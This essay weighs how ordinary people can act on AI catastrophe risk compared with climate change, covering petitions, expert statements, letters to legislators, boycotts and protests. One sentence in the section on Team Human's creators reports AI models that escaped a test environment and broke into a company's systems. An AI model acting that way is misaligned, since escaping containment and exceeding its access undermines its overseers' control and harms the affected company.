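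Private acts can add up against climate change because much of the problem comes from households. Ivanova and colleagues link about 65 percent of global emissions, directly or indirectly, to household consumption. The risk of AI catastrophe comes mostly from what a few companies may build, and a family that gives up chatbots doesn't make the next system any safer. The family's decision may cost a company a little income, but nobody can say how much that lowers the chance of a catastrophe, if at all.

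### The arithmetic of one person's effect

One household's saving is still tiny compared with global emissions, which Ivanova and colleagues put at 6.3 tonnes per person in 2011, or about 44 billion tonnes for seven billion people. Giving up a car removes roughly one part in 18 billion of that total. But the saving doesn't depend on what anyone else does, and a million people who give up their cars save a million times as much.

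Political action often works differently, because a government either acts or it doesn't. Suppose a government would open talks on an AI treaty once a certain number of voters had asked for them, and that this number is equally likely to be anything from one to ten million. Each of the first ten million requests then has a one in ten million chance of starting the talks, and otherwise changes nothing.

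A person might give up a car, ask for a climate law that would cut emissions by 50 million tonnes, or ask for an AI treaty that would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. The saving from giving up a car is Wynes and Nicholas's estimate. The effects of the law and the treaty are invented for this comparison, as is the one in ten million chance that one person's request decides whether either is adopted.

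giving up the car = 2.4 tonnes, for certain

asking for the law = 50,000,000 tonnes × 1/10,000,000 = 5 tonnes on average

asking for the treaty = 8,000,000,000 deaths × 1/100 × 1/10,000,000 = 8 deaths prevented on average

In this example, asking for the law is worth about twice as much as giving up the car, even though asking will almost certainly achieve nothing. The treaty looks better still. The campaign group PauseAI reasons similarly in *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, arguing that a 1 percent chance of 8 billion deaths matters as much as the certain death of 80 million people.

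The estimate that one letter would save eight lives is high enough to be suspicious. Someone else might put the letter's chance of making the difference at one in ten billion and think the treaty would lower the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point. They would get 0.0008 deaths prevented, ten thousand times fewer, and no evidence shows whose guess is closer. The true figure could even be negative if the treaty held back careful developers and let reckless ones get ahead.

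When the calculation includes eight billion lives, almost any action can look worthwhile, even standing on a street corner with a placard. This makes the calculation a poor guide to choosing between actions. To choose, a person would need to know whether a letter is more likely than a placard to influence a government, and by how much.

People can support a law they doubt would work. Similarly, someone who accepted all the invented numbers could say in a survey that writing to a legislator doesn't work and still think their own letter was well worth writing.

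Skipping a flight cuts emissions less certainly than giving up a car. The plane takes off whether or not one passenger stays at home, and the airline cuts a flight only when enough people stop buying tickets. The published figure of 1.6 tonnes makes the saving look more certain than it is, and is better understood as an average over many cases in which nothing changes and a few in which a flight is cut. Nobody has published a figure for a letter about AI, or for most political action on climate. Wynes and Nicholas did not quantify civic actions such as voting and petitions, and Ivanova and colleagues left political engagement out of their review.

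People may find it easier to keep going when they can see results. Bandura argued that people's own successes make them more confident. Someone who gives up driving to help the climate can see that they no longer buy petrol, but someone who writes ten letters about AI may get ten form replies and never learn whether the letters had any effect.

### What campaigners suggest instead

*How can average people contribute to AI safety?* quotes the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, who thinks most people are "acutely aware of AI but powerless". He believes only employees of AI companies and some people in government and the military can influence how AI develops.

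Wiblin (2026) disagrees. His article *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, published in November by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, offers seven projects for people who can't switch to working on AI full time. He concedes that each person has only a modest effect, but thinks the public as a whole could have more influence than the AI companies. He argues that only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence, and that they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, which come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known locations. In his view, the US government could stop them with little difficulty if that were its top priority.

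Wiblin's argument supports the third link in the chain, the belief that action by those in power would lower the risk. It is fairly convincing for one country. The concentration that leaves households with nothing to cut could make a law easier to enforce, because regulators would have far fewer places to inspect than if they had to check every home's boiler and car. The argument is less convincing for other countries. Wiblin's reply to people like the student who expects developers abroad to carry on regardless is that the United States could brief China on the dangers, offer it concessions, threaten it or, as a last resort, sabotage its projects. Sabotage is a weak reason for confidence because it could start a conflict.

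The first three projects on Wiblin's list are sharing concerns with friends, family and colleagues, speaking out on social media, and contacting elected representatives. All three relate to the second link, the belief that the act influences those in power, although talking to a friend can influence them only if the friend then influences someone else.

Wiblin wants ordinary people to keep posting their real views on social media to counter bots. He says someone is paying for huge numbers of automated posts on X against AI regulation, and that journalists and policymakers may mistake them for public opinion. He doesn't know who is behind the bots, and says only that the tactic "probably works". If officials learn that much of what they read is automated, they may discount real people's posts too. A post also doesn't usually show that its author can vote for the politician who reads it.

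Other campaigners try to strengthen the first link, people's belief that they can do the act, by making the task very small. ControlAI, which wants to prohibit the development of superintelligence, recommends a scheme called Microcommit to anyone who can spare five minutes a week. ControlAI's *How You Can Help* also offers a tool for contacting legislators that takes one to three minutes. The retired nurse who gave up on her email might well manage that. But ControlAI also promises that every call, email and letter makes "a massive difference", which is hard to believe of any single message. A person who takes the promise literally may be disappointed when nothing happens.

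Newsletters have begun to suggest small actions on AI to people who signed up for other causes. *Chop Wood, Carry Water 9/10* (Craven, 2026), a newsletter of political actions, included AI alongside election protection and a campaign in Maine. Craven had read that AI could end humanity within the decade, and she compared Congress's paralysis on AI to its paralysis on climate change. Her readers are used to political tasks, so they may need less persuading that they can do one more.

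Grace (2026), in *Memo*, proposes a group called Firebell, whose members would endorse a statement that AI is an emergency and "make noise" about it. They might raise the subject at Thanksgiving, ring bells across a city at eight every night, or wear bell earrings. A leaderboard might track who recruits the most members. Nearly anyone could do some of this, and a large membership could show politicians how many people are worried. But a fire alarm works because people know to leave the building, and if Firebell's members mainly recruit other members, someone still has to tell a government what to do.

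Donations get around the first link, because the donor pays someone else to do what they feel unable to do. The nurse could fund people who know what an AI safety law should require. *Take Action*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists groups that accept donations, including the AI Policy Institute and Encode Justice. Some people can also contribute far more than others by donating, whereas each person can sign a petition only once.

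The effect of a donation is harder to measure for AI than for climate change. Someone who buys carbon offsets pays by the tonne, though the seller may exaggerate. A campaign against AI catastrophe has no such unit, so a donor has to judge it by intermediate results, such as how many legislators it has persuaded. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that grassroots groups may be the most underfunded part of AI safety, given how urgent and promising their work is, and that they need money within weeks. The post probably presents these groups favourably, because Gates founded one and most of the organisations wrote their own descriptions. A group can also need money without being likely to achieve much with it.

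### Protests, boycotts and data centres

Protest serves the second link by showing officials that people care enough to give up their time. PauseAI tells people who feel powerless that going to a protest "is not that hard". About 300 people came to its London protest in February 2026, its largest up to then. Polls already show that far more people than that want AI companies to slow down. But officials may doubt how much those people care, and a small turnout could convince them that few care very much. Even so, 300 people may be enough to attract a reporter or start a local group.

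Cancelling an AI subscription looks more like giving up a car, since a person can do it alone in a few minutes and save money. But if a subscription costs $20 a month, nearly 42 million people would have to cancel for a year to withhold $10 billion from AI companies. That is less than Wiblin's estimate of what the machines cost, and investors could replace some of the lost income. If people cancel one chatbot and subscribe to another, their money still goes to an AI company.

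A boycott might do better by embarrassing one company into making a specific promise. It would then serve the second link, with executives rather than ministers as the people in power. The company would need to know why customers are leaving and what would bring them back. If someone cancels without saying why, the company can't tell whether they are protesting or have just lost interest in the product.

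Campaigns against local data centres have had much clearer results. By spring 2026, more than 800 community groups in 49 US states were organising against them, over twice as many as at the start of the year. Community opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025, and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. In one small Pennsylvania town, a petition with just over 1,800 signatures ended a project. The campaigns could draw on many more supporters, since seven in ten Americans in a May 2026 Gallup poll opposed data centres near their communities.

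These campaigns have advantages that campaigns against AI catastrophe lack. Residents know where the building would go, local officials often have a say in whether it is built, and everyone can see whether the campaign has won.

It is unclear whether the campaigns make an AI catastrophe less likely. Most of the opponents are worried about water, noise and electricity bills, and many would presumably be satisfied if the company built somewhere else. A company that can't build in Pennsylvania may try Texas, or a country with weaker safety rules. Much of the construction is delayed rather than cancelled, so the dollar figures overstate how much computing power the campaigns have prevented. If opposition became strong enough almost everywhere, it could slow AI development without any national law. Until then, the campaigns give people good reason to believe in the first two links but much less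 reason to believe in the third.

### Whether having fewer options matters

Having more ways to act on climate change helps only if people choose well among them, and they often don't. Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*, recruited 1,201 Americans whom a screening survey placed in the most worried group, the "Alarmed". Participants ranked 14 actions by how much each would reduce a person's emissions. Those who received no help placed the actions an average of 4.26 places from their true ranks. Random ordering would give an average error of about 4.6 places, so even very worried people did only slightly better than chance. Talking to a chatbot that had climate information and personalised its advice reduced the error to 4.01 places.

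Schools may be part of the problem. Wynes and Nicholas found 216 recommended actions in ten Canadian science textbooks, and only eight of those recommendations were for one of the four actions they considered most effective. Seven of the ten books recommended recycling. AI risk has no equivalent of recycling to distract people from more useful actions. But political actions can differ just as widely in effectiveness, and nobody has a true ranking of them to compare with people's guesses.

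Private acts could also make people less willing to support laws. Werfel (2017), in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy*, found this effect in public opinion and attributed it to a sense that household action had already made enough progress. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes a similar result among 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. Those who read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste supported climate policy for agriculture less than those who read nothing. The information was less likely to reduce their support for biodiversity policy, as one would expect if they felt they had done enough for the climate in particular.

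If AI worked the same way, someone who had cancelled a chatbot subscription might also feel that they had done their part. Campaigners might then benefit from having only political actions to offer, because there would be no private action for people to mistake for a solution.

This advantage is probably small. *Moderating spillover* found that thinking about one's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can even increase it. One condition for the reduction was that the policy seemed to impose its costs on individuals rather than industry. AI companies would bear most of the direct cost of safety rules, so private acts would probably do little to weaken support for them. Private acts might weaken support for a long pause more, if people expected to lose tools they rely on at work.

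Remshard and colleagues' experiment also seems reassuring, but it could have missed a drop in policy support caused by thinking about one's own good deeds. Support for climate policies averaged about 86 out of 100 among people who had discussed personal actions with the specialised chatbot and about 85 among those who had no conversation. Everyone in the study, including the second group, had first had the chance to describe what they already did about climate change, so any such drop could have occurred in both groups.

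Campaigners may be able to avoid the problem by describing private acts as steps towards the larger goal of limiting climate change, as Raimi (2021) recommends in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*. A person who sees cycling to work as a first step has less reason to stop there.

Small private acts may also build habits and a sense of identity. Someone who cycles to work for the sake of the climate is reminded daily why they do it, and may come to think of themselves as an environmentalist, the sort of person who would also go to a public meeting. Wynes and Nicholas recommend reaching adolescents partly because they are forming lifelong habits and can change how their households behave. A fifteen-year-old who is too young to vote can still stop eating meat for the sake of the climate, but she has nothing comparable to practise at home if she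 is worried about AI.

Some studies find that one green act leads to others, while some find that people do less afterwards, and there are few examples from climate change. Even if such acts do help, AI campaigners may not need a private substitute. Bandura thought that confidence carries over most reliably between similar tasks, so sending a few short messages to a legislator may prepare someone better for speaking at a hearing than years of recycling would. Grace's bell earrings could provide the sense of identity, but they could also make someone feel that wearing them is enough. Firebell could find out which happens by tracking what its members do next.

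## Petitions and public statements

Signing a petition is about the easiest political act a campaign can ask for, so few people should doubt that they can do it. They are more likely to doubt that a signature influences anyone in power. That doubt is hard to answer because organisers usually publish how many people signed but very little about what happened next.

### What a signature could do

A petition's most obvious purpose is to show legislators how many people agree with it. Polls do this better, since pollsters try to find a sample that resembles the public, whereas a petition counts only people who saw it and chose to sign. The largest AI petition with a published total, Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, has 134,015 signatures. Even if every signer were an American adult, that would be only about one in 2,000 of them. Yet a clear majority of likely voters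 in the Data for Progress poll backed a pause and a ban. A legislator who judged support by signatures alone would therefore greatly underestimate it.

A petition can show a legislator that people cared enough to act and that some of them live in the legislator's district, which a national poll usually can't. Signing is weak evidence of concern when it takes only a minute, but knowing that some signers are constituents may be more useful. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition that YouTube creators are promoting, collects postcodes so that the organisers can send each signature to the signer's own representative.

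Signatures can also inform other people who share the concern. Both the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety have said that they want their statements to create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. Suppose ten engineers at an AI company each worry privately about losing control of AI, but each assumes that the other nine would laugh at the idea. All ten keep quiet, and each takes the others' silence as confirmation. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which most people hold a view but wrongly think that few others do. A public list with all ten names would correct the mistake for everyone at once.

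Petitions also give organisers a contact list. Ekō, an online campaigning group, collects a name, email address and country from everyone who signs its AI petition, and tells them it will update them about "this and similar campaigns" unless they opt out. If a vote comes up a year later, Ekō can ask those people to do something harder than signing a petition. A petition could therefore be useful even if no official ever reads it.

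As with environmentally friendly acts at home, signing a petition or statement could make people more willing to take further action, or it could leave them feeling that they have done their part. Campaigns that treat signatures as a first step are counting on people to do more after signing.

### Letters signed mainly by experts

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The institute's *FLI Open Letters* reports 31,810 signers. The laboratories did not pause their training. GPS Daily's *Left right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* reports that Elon Musk, one of the most famous signers, later founded his own AI company, xAI.

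Two months later the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk. It required no specific action, which probably helped it attract people who had not signed the pause letter. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had complained that the earlier letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He signed the new statement, although Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out that its 22 words contained even less nuance.

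The signers of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* were mostly scientists, company heads and other prominent people, and the statement was persuasive because of who they were. A reader who knew nothing about AI could reason that people who had built careers on the technology were unlikely to call it a possible cause of extinction for no reason. Ten thousand more signatures from the general public would not have strengthened that argument. Politicians could have learned something from them about how people might vote, but the organisers weren't trying to show that.

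The statement also committed its signers to very little. It did not call for a pause or any particular law, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He thinks that many people have become much worse on AI risk since 2023, and that it would be interesting to ask the signers to reaffirm what they signed. If he is right, signing the statement was a poor predictor of what even well-informed people would do later.

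A more recent expert statement makes a narrower request. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signers said that competition prevents any company or country from safely slowing down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate.

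Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported soon afterwards that Altman had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. By the autumn, according to Team Human, the heads of all four leading AI companies were publicly calling for a slowdown. The employees may have made it easier for them to do so. But AI had also made unsettling leaps in ability that summer, which could have influenced both the employees and their bosses. The signatories of the 2023 letter had asked laboratories to do something that each had a strong reason not to do first. Asking a government to make everyone slow down together avoids that problem, but the government still has to be persuaded.

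### Mass sign-ups

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute opened a statement for anyone to sign. Signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. The institute's newsletter reported more than 15,000 signatures on the first day, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* soon reported 50,000. The Future of Life Institute now lists 134,015. A lower, presumably earlier total of 71,390 included 5,000 people who had signed through Ekō.

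The press covered the launch widely, partly because people as politically opposed as Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, had both signed. Eleven months later, Sanders and Casar proposed their bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The bill goes further than the statement, which would lift the ban once its two conditions were met. Nobody has shown that the statement led to the bill, and a politician worried about AI in September 2026 had plenty of other reasons to act.

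The two conditions reappeared almost word for word in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which a coalition of unions, churches, conservative media figures and progressive groups issued in March 2026. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's press release, describes 33 principles under five headings. They include an end to the race to superintelligence, compulsory labels on bots, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives in some cases of serious harm. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists 908 individuals and 313 organisations as endorsers.

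Ekō runs the public version of the declaration and hopes to make it the largest campaign on AI in history. In Ekō's *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026), organisers say that one million signatures would give them "a powerful public mandate" to take to legislators, regulators and technology executives. The declaration would prohibit superintelligence for now, but the pledge that people sign on that page doesn't mention superintelligence. Signers support a future in which AI serves humanity, and ask governments and companies to protect dignity, creativity, work and relationships and to hold powerful AI companies accountable. An executive who is trying to build superintelligence could sincerely sign that. A million signatures would show that many people are uneasy about AI, which polls have already shown, but a legislator could fairly deny that they amounted to a demand for a ban.

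The declaration's breadth also makes its results hard to judge. In November 2026, after the US Senate elections, Kleinman (2026) said in *Statement*, on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, that the pro-human movement was winning. But the institute had planned to spend up to $8 million on advertisements in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Even if the campaign influenced those elections, the advertisements could have had more effect than the signatures.

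Team Human's signers make a simpler demand for a global slowdown through international agreements. Under the organisers' plan, governments would track the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, and a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would check that countries comply. The organisers argue that governments "won't act without seeing how much the public cares". The Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in autumn 2026. The sign-up page doesn't show how many people have signed.

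Team Human's main asset is the audience of the creators who back it. They have more than 300 million subscribers between them, though someone who follows five of them is counted five times. The engineer Mark Rober has 83.1 million and the science channel Kurzgesagt 25.6 million. If one subscription in a thousand led to a signature, Team Human would have 300,000 signatures, more than twice the total for the superintelligence statement. AI safety groups had already been recruiting video makers for some time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering in Berkeley, California, where people who usually make videos about romance novels or climate change learned how to talk about rogue AI.

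These creators have different dangers in mind. One signed because AI models had escaped a test environment and broken into a company's systems, another because she wants to fight misinformation, and a third to protect the environment. Their followers probably vary as much. People can want the same treaty for different reasons, so the signatures still have value. But, as with campaigns about jobs or children, a narrower measure such as rules on deepfakes might satisfy many of the people who signed.

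Petitions for the Sanders and Casar bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, are less open to misunderstanding, because each signer asks Congress to pass a named bill. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, runs one of them, *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Three others are on Resistbot, a service that passes signers' messages to officials. *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* had 1,309 signers, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!* had 645, and *Push for congressional regulation of AI*, which adds demands about data centres and an emergency off-switch, had 686.

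| Statement or petition | Opened | What signers ask for | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause Giant AI Experiments | March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems | 31,810 |
| Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 | A ban until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it | 134,015 |
| The Pro-Human AI Declaration | March 2026 | 33 principles, including the same ban | 908 people and 313 organisations, plus an unpublished number through Ekō |
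| Pacing the Frontier | July 2026 | US support for international tools to pace automated AI research | 1,171 at first, later more than 1,300 |
| Team Human | 2026 | A global slowdown through international agreements | No total shown |
| Three Resistbot petitions | September 2026 | The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 2,640 in all |

A petition's total depends on how many people saw it as well as on how many agreed, so the bottom row isn't good evidence that people lose interest when a petition names a bill. The superintelligence statement has had a year of publicity and accepts signatures from the whole world, while two individual members of the public started the first two Resistbot petitions on the same September day. The largest of these petitions got 1,235 of its 1,309 signatures in a single week, perhaps because somebody with a big following shared it. Resistbot also sells promotion,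 at about $10 to reach 160 possible signers. The superintelligence statement's 134,015 signatures would be an excellent result if a million people saw it, but if a hundred million did, nearly all of them chose not to sign.

### How often petitions get an official answer

Most petitions have no agreed number of signatures at which anyone must respond, but on the UK Parliament's petitions site, the government responds to any petition that reaches 10,000 signatures. At 100,000, Parliament considers the petition for debate.

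Yasseri, Hale and Margetts (2017), in *Rapid rise and decay in petition signing*, followed about 20,000 petitions on the British government's earlier petition site. More than 99 percent never reached 10,000 signatures, and only 0.1 percent, or about 20 petitions, reached 100,000. A typical petition's signing rate collapsed within hours of its launch, so one that starts slowly has little chance of recovering.

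Some AI petitions on the UK Parliament's current site have drawn few signatures or been rejected. Woolley's *Seek a global ban on superintelligence*, which asked the government to negotiate an international ban, had 63 signatures while it was open. *Review and Regulate AI to Protect Jobs and Prevent Mass Unemployment* had 66. Parliament rejected a third petition, *Call for international halt to Artificial General Intelligence research*, before anyone could sign it.

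The 99 percent failure rate is a poor guide to what an organised campaign could achieve, because anyone with five supporters can start a petition, and most people who do have no mailing list or publicity. A group with 50,000 British email addresses could reach 10,000 signatures if one in five people on the list signed. Only British citizens and UK residents can sign, so a campaign would have to count its eligible supporters separately from its international total.

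Reaching a threshold is a modest success. The government can answer a petition with 10,000 signatures by explaining why it won't do what the signers ask, and a debate need not end in a vote on a law. But a written reply commits the government to a public position that campaigners can quote back to it. Campaigners can also show the reply to signers, which could affect whether signers think they can help, because it is some evidence that their signatures reached the government, even if the answer is no.

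### Does signing replace harder action?

Critics of online petitions call them slacktivism, meaning easy public support that replaces more demanding action. They worry that a person who might have written to a legislator will sign a petition instead, feel better, and do nothing more. If this happens often, a campaign that collects a million signatures could get fewer letters than it would have without the petition.

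The best-known evidence comes from *The Nature of Slacktivism* (Kristofferson, White and Peloza, 2014). In several studies, the researchers offered people a free way to show support for a cause, such as a pin, a Facebook group or a petition, and later asked them for money or time. In one study, shortly before Remembrance Day, they gave some Canadian students a poppy to wear, some a poppy in an envelope, and some nothing. Further along, another researcher asked them all to donate to veterans. Students with a poppy in an envelope gave more than twice as much on average as those wearing one.

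Kristofferson and colleagues explain the difference by two motives. A person who supports a cause publicly has already made a good impression, and agreeing to the next request would add little to it. A person who supports it privately is more likely to conclude that they care about the cause, which gives them a reason to act consistently when someone asks for more. The gap shrank when people thought about how well the cause matched their own values. People who already felt closely connected to a cause helped whether their first act had been public or private.

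In the poppy study, students who wore a poppy gave no less than students who had received nothing, and students who showed their support privately gave more. People often cite this research as proof that token support reduces later help, but here public support merely failed to increase it. Slacktivism would do real harm only if people who signed a petition then did less than they would have done if nobody had offered them one, and the students who wore a poppy didn't do less.

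Other experiments suggest that signing a petition can lead to further action. In *Compliance Without Pressure*, Freedman and Fraser (1966) sent a researcher door to door in a Californian suburb to ask residents to sign a petition for safer driving or for keeping California beautiful. About two weeks later, someone else asked the same residents to let him put up a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign in their front gardens. Nearly half agreed, compared with about 17 percent of residents whom nobody had visited before. The petition about California's beauty worked about as well as the one about driving, so signing seems to have made people more willing to help with public causes generally.

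That effect is huge and probably not typical. Beaman and colleagues (1983) pooled fifteen years of similar experiments and found a small average effect. The residents also had to say yes to a person on their doorstep, which is different from clicking a button.

Lee and Hsieh (2013), in *Does Slacktivism Hurt Activism?*, studied an online petition about gun control. People who signed were more likely to donate to a related charity afterwards, while people who declined gave more to an unrelated one, as if to make up for not signing. Because people chose whether to sign, those who did may have cared more about the issue from the start, and might have donated just as readily without the petition.

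### What carries over to AI petitions

Whether the poppy result applies to AI depends on who sees the signature. A name among 134,015 others is technically public, but the signer's friends are unlikely to see it, so signing may be more like keeping the poppy in the envelope. Posting about Team Human on Instagram is much closer to wearing the poppy. A campaign that pushes every signer to share the petition could be making a private act public.

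Sharing also brings in new signers, who could easily make up for the loss. Suppose, using invented rates, that 5 percent of people who sign a petition without posting about it later call a legislator, but only 3 percent of those who post do. If nobody posts, 10,000 signers make 500 calls. If everyone posts, it takes about 16,700 signers to make that many (500 ÷ 0.03). Sharing would therefore produce as many calls if every ten original signers brought in about seven more who behave as they do. A campaign with a famous promoter might recruit that many, but the British data on how quickly petitions stall suggest that most would fall short.

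The later request in these studies was also much easier than the requests that would test an AI campaign. Donating a dollar to veterans requires no knowledge of veterans' policy, but someone who has signed a petition for an AI treaty and then gets an email asking for a letter about it may find, like the retired nurse, that they can't explain what they are asking for. They could be willing to write the letter but no more able to than before they signed. The consistency studies give campaigns some reason to ask signers for more, soon and on the same subject, but no reason to expect that signing will overcome a lack of confidence.

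For the same reason, the largest sign-ups may produce the least committed signers. Someone who signs because a favourite YouTuber asked them to may care more about the YouTuber than about AI. In Kristofferson and colleagues' terms, this person has a weak connection to the cause, so the difference between public and private support should matter most for such signers.

### What campaigns could publish

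Campaigns could settle much of this with records they probably already have. The most useful figure would be the share of signers who go on to call a legislator, donate or volunteer within, say, three months. If 5 percent of 134,015 signers did so, that would be about 6,700 people, but a tenth of a percent would be only 134, fewer than came to PauseAI's London protest. Campaigns could also report how many people saw the petition, how many signers were already on a mailing list, and how many live in each legislative district.

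A follow-up rate could still mislead without a comparison. Suppose a campaign emails 10,000 supporters asking them to sign a petition. If 3,000 sign and 5 percent of the signers later write to a legislator, that makes 150 letters. If the campaign had instead asked all 10,000 to write straight away and 2 percent had done so, it would have had 200 letters but no petition. Someone who saw only the 5 percent rate would not know that asking for signatures first had led to 50 fewer letters.

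To test whether signing a petition affects how many people write letters, a campaign could split its mailing list at random, ask one half to sign first and the other half to write immediately, and count the letters from each. A second test could invite a random half of the signers to post about the petition, and not the other half. Team Human is well placed to try both because it collects email addresses and postcodes and already sends signers to a page about what to do next.

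## Contacting legislators

In *Constituent Engagement Survey Results* (Moses, Neblo and Minozzi, 2025), about 22 percent of 1,001 US adults said they had contacted a member of Congress in the past year. People tend to exaggerate how politically active they are, and in his testimony to Congress, *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, Neblo (2025) put the true figure at about one in seven.

### From the web form to the office

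Campaign groups try to make writing to a legislator almost as easy as signing a petition. With a typical tool, the sender enters an address or postcode, and the tool looks up their representatives, offers a draft message and sends it. The Center for AI Safety's *Take Action on AI* finds the sender's federal and state representatives and lets the sender write to them with a personalised message. Food & Water Watch's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence* supplies a finished letter supporting the Sanders and Casar bill, so the sender only has to fill in a name and contact details before sending it.

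The sender's address matters because legislators care most about people who can vote for them. Many state legislative offices discarded messages from people who lived outside their districts, according to Faunalytics' *Communicating With U.S. Legislators*.

A finished letter would spare the retired nurse from having to explain what AI safety rules should require. But it also means that an office receives the same letter many times, and a staff member who has read a few copies will easily recognise the next. The Food & Water Watch letter, for example, misspells the name of the AI company Anthropic twice and says Sanders and Casar will soon introduce the bill, although they already have.

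*How congressional offices process constituent communication*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes what happens after a message arrives. Junior staff and interns sort and log it. If the office has an approved reply on the subject, a junior employee usually sends it. Otherwise, senior staff often help write one and almost always have to approve it. Most offices also compile reports on their mail, about two-thirds of them weekly.

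The first few letters on an unfamiliar subject may therefore get more senior attention than the thousandth, which staff mostly just add to a count. A large enough count can still matter. The average House office received an estimated 65,000 emails in 2020, or about 1,250 a week, and staff estimate that at least two-thirds of incoming messages are form letters. At that volume, an office would probably notice several hundred letters about AI in a week but would be unlikely to notice ten.

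### What staff say influences a legislator

The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that works with congressional offices, asked staff how much different kinds of contact would influence a member who had not yet reached a firm decision. The answers below come from 194 senior managers and mail staff surveyed in late 2010, and were published in *Perceptions of Citizen Advocacy on Capitol Hill* (2011).

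| Contact with the Washington office | A lot of influence | Some influence |
|---|---|---|
| Visit from a constituent | 46% | 51% |
| Contact from a constituent who represents others | 36% | 60% |
| Individual letter by post | 20% | 70% |
| Individual email | 19% | 69% |
| Phone call | 14% | 72% |
| Visit from a lobbyist | 8% | 74% |
| Form email | 1% | 50% |

Letters and emails scored almost the same, but evidence that a person had written the message themselves helped. One reason may be that 53 percent of staff thought most form campaigns sent messages without the constituent's knowledge or approval. Staff also seem to need far fewer personal messages than form messages before they respond. Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Congressional Management Foundation Resources* cites a survey in which 70 percent of staff said that fewer than 50 personalised emails would get their office's attention, while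 only 16 percent said that fewer than 50 form emails would make it consider the request.

These figures are staff opinions, not records of votes. Staff may find it awkward to say that lobbyists have more influence than voters, and they may not notice how much a lobbyist has influenced them. The question was about undecided members, and a legislator whose party has already taken a position on AI may not be undecided. The ranking of visits above form emails is more believable than any single percentage, because the gap is large and because in the foundation's 2004 and 2015 surveys, more than 90 percent of staff also thought visits would have influence.

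People who feel unqualified to discuss AI may have more to offer than they think. In the Congressional Management Foundation's *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (2017), 91 percent of congressional staff said it would help to know how a bill would affect their district or state, but only 9 percent often received it. Seventy-nine percent wanted personal stories related to the bill, and 18 percent often got them. A nurse, for example, could write about how a hospital where she worked tests a new drug before giving it to patients, and ask why AI companies face no such requirement.

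Training can help too. After food bank volunteers took 40 hours of advocacy training over four months, 97 percent of the congressional staff who met them agreed that the volunteers were very prepared. Only 12 percent of staff said the same of a typical constituent. But few people who are worried about AI will spend 40 hours training before their first meeting.

### Why most people don't write

Moses and colleagues asked the 782 people who had not contacted Congress in the past year why they hadn't, and let them choose several reasons. The most common, at 40.5 percent, was that their member of Congress doesn't care about the concerns of people like them. Nearly 35 percent said the member's opinion wouldn't change. Both answers suggest low external political efficacy, the belief that government responds to people like them. Low self-efficacy was nearly as common, with 37 percent saying that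 contacting a member was too difficult. About 22 percent said it took too much time, and 16 percent thought a member of Congress couldn't really change anything.

In the same survey, 65 percent of all respondents thought their representatives were at least somewhat interested in what they had to say, while 31 percent thought their representatives had little or no interest. That is consistent with the finding about people who had not contacted a member, because those who said that members don't care make up only about 32 percent of the whole sample. A large minority of Americans, but not a majority, seem to have given up on being heard.

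A web form helps people who find the process slow or difficult, but not people who think nobody listens. The survey's list of answers also left out the nurse's reason, which was not understanding an issue well enough to write about it. The questions covered contacting Congress about any issue, and that reason could be much more common for AI than for, say, taxes.

### ControlAI's messages and its meetings

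ControlAI gives the public tools for contacting legislators and also sends its own staff to meet them. Andrea (2026), writing for the group about its 2025 report, says that more than 30,000 people used the tools to send over 160,000 messages to US and UK lawmakers between December 2024 and January 2026. That average of about five messages each doesn't necessarily mean people corresponded at length, since an American who wrote twice to both senators and their representative would send six. On its page about its US work, ControlAI reports a total of over 195,000 messages.

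These numbers are small when spread across Congress. British subscribers had sent a little over 10,000 emails by May 2026, so about 150,000 of the first 160,000 messages probably went to the United States. If all of those had been divided equally among the 535 members of Congress, each would have received about 280 in 14 months, less than half a percent of an average House office's email. Some offices may have received many more.

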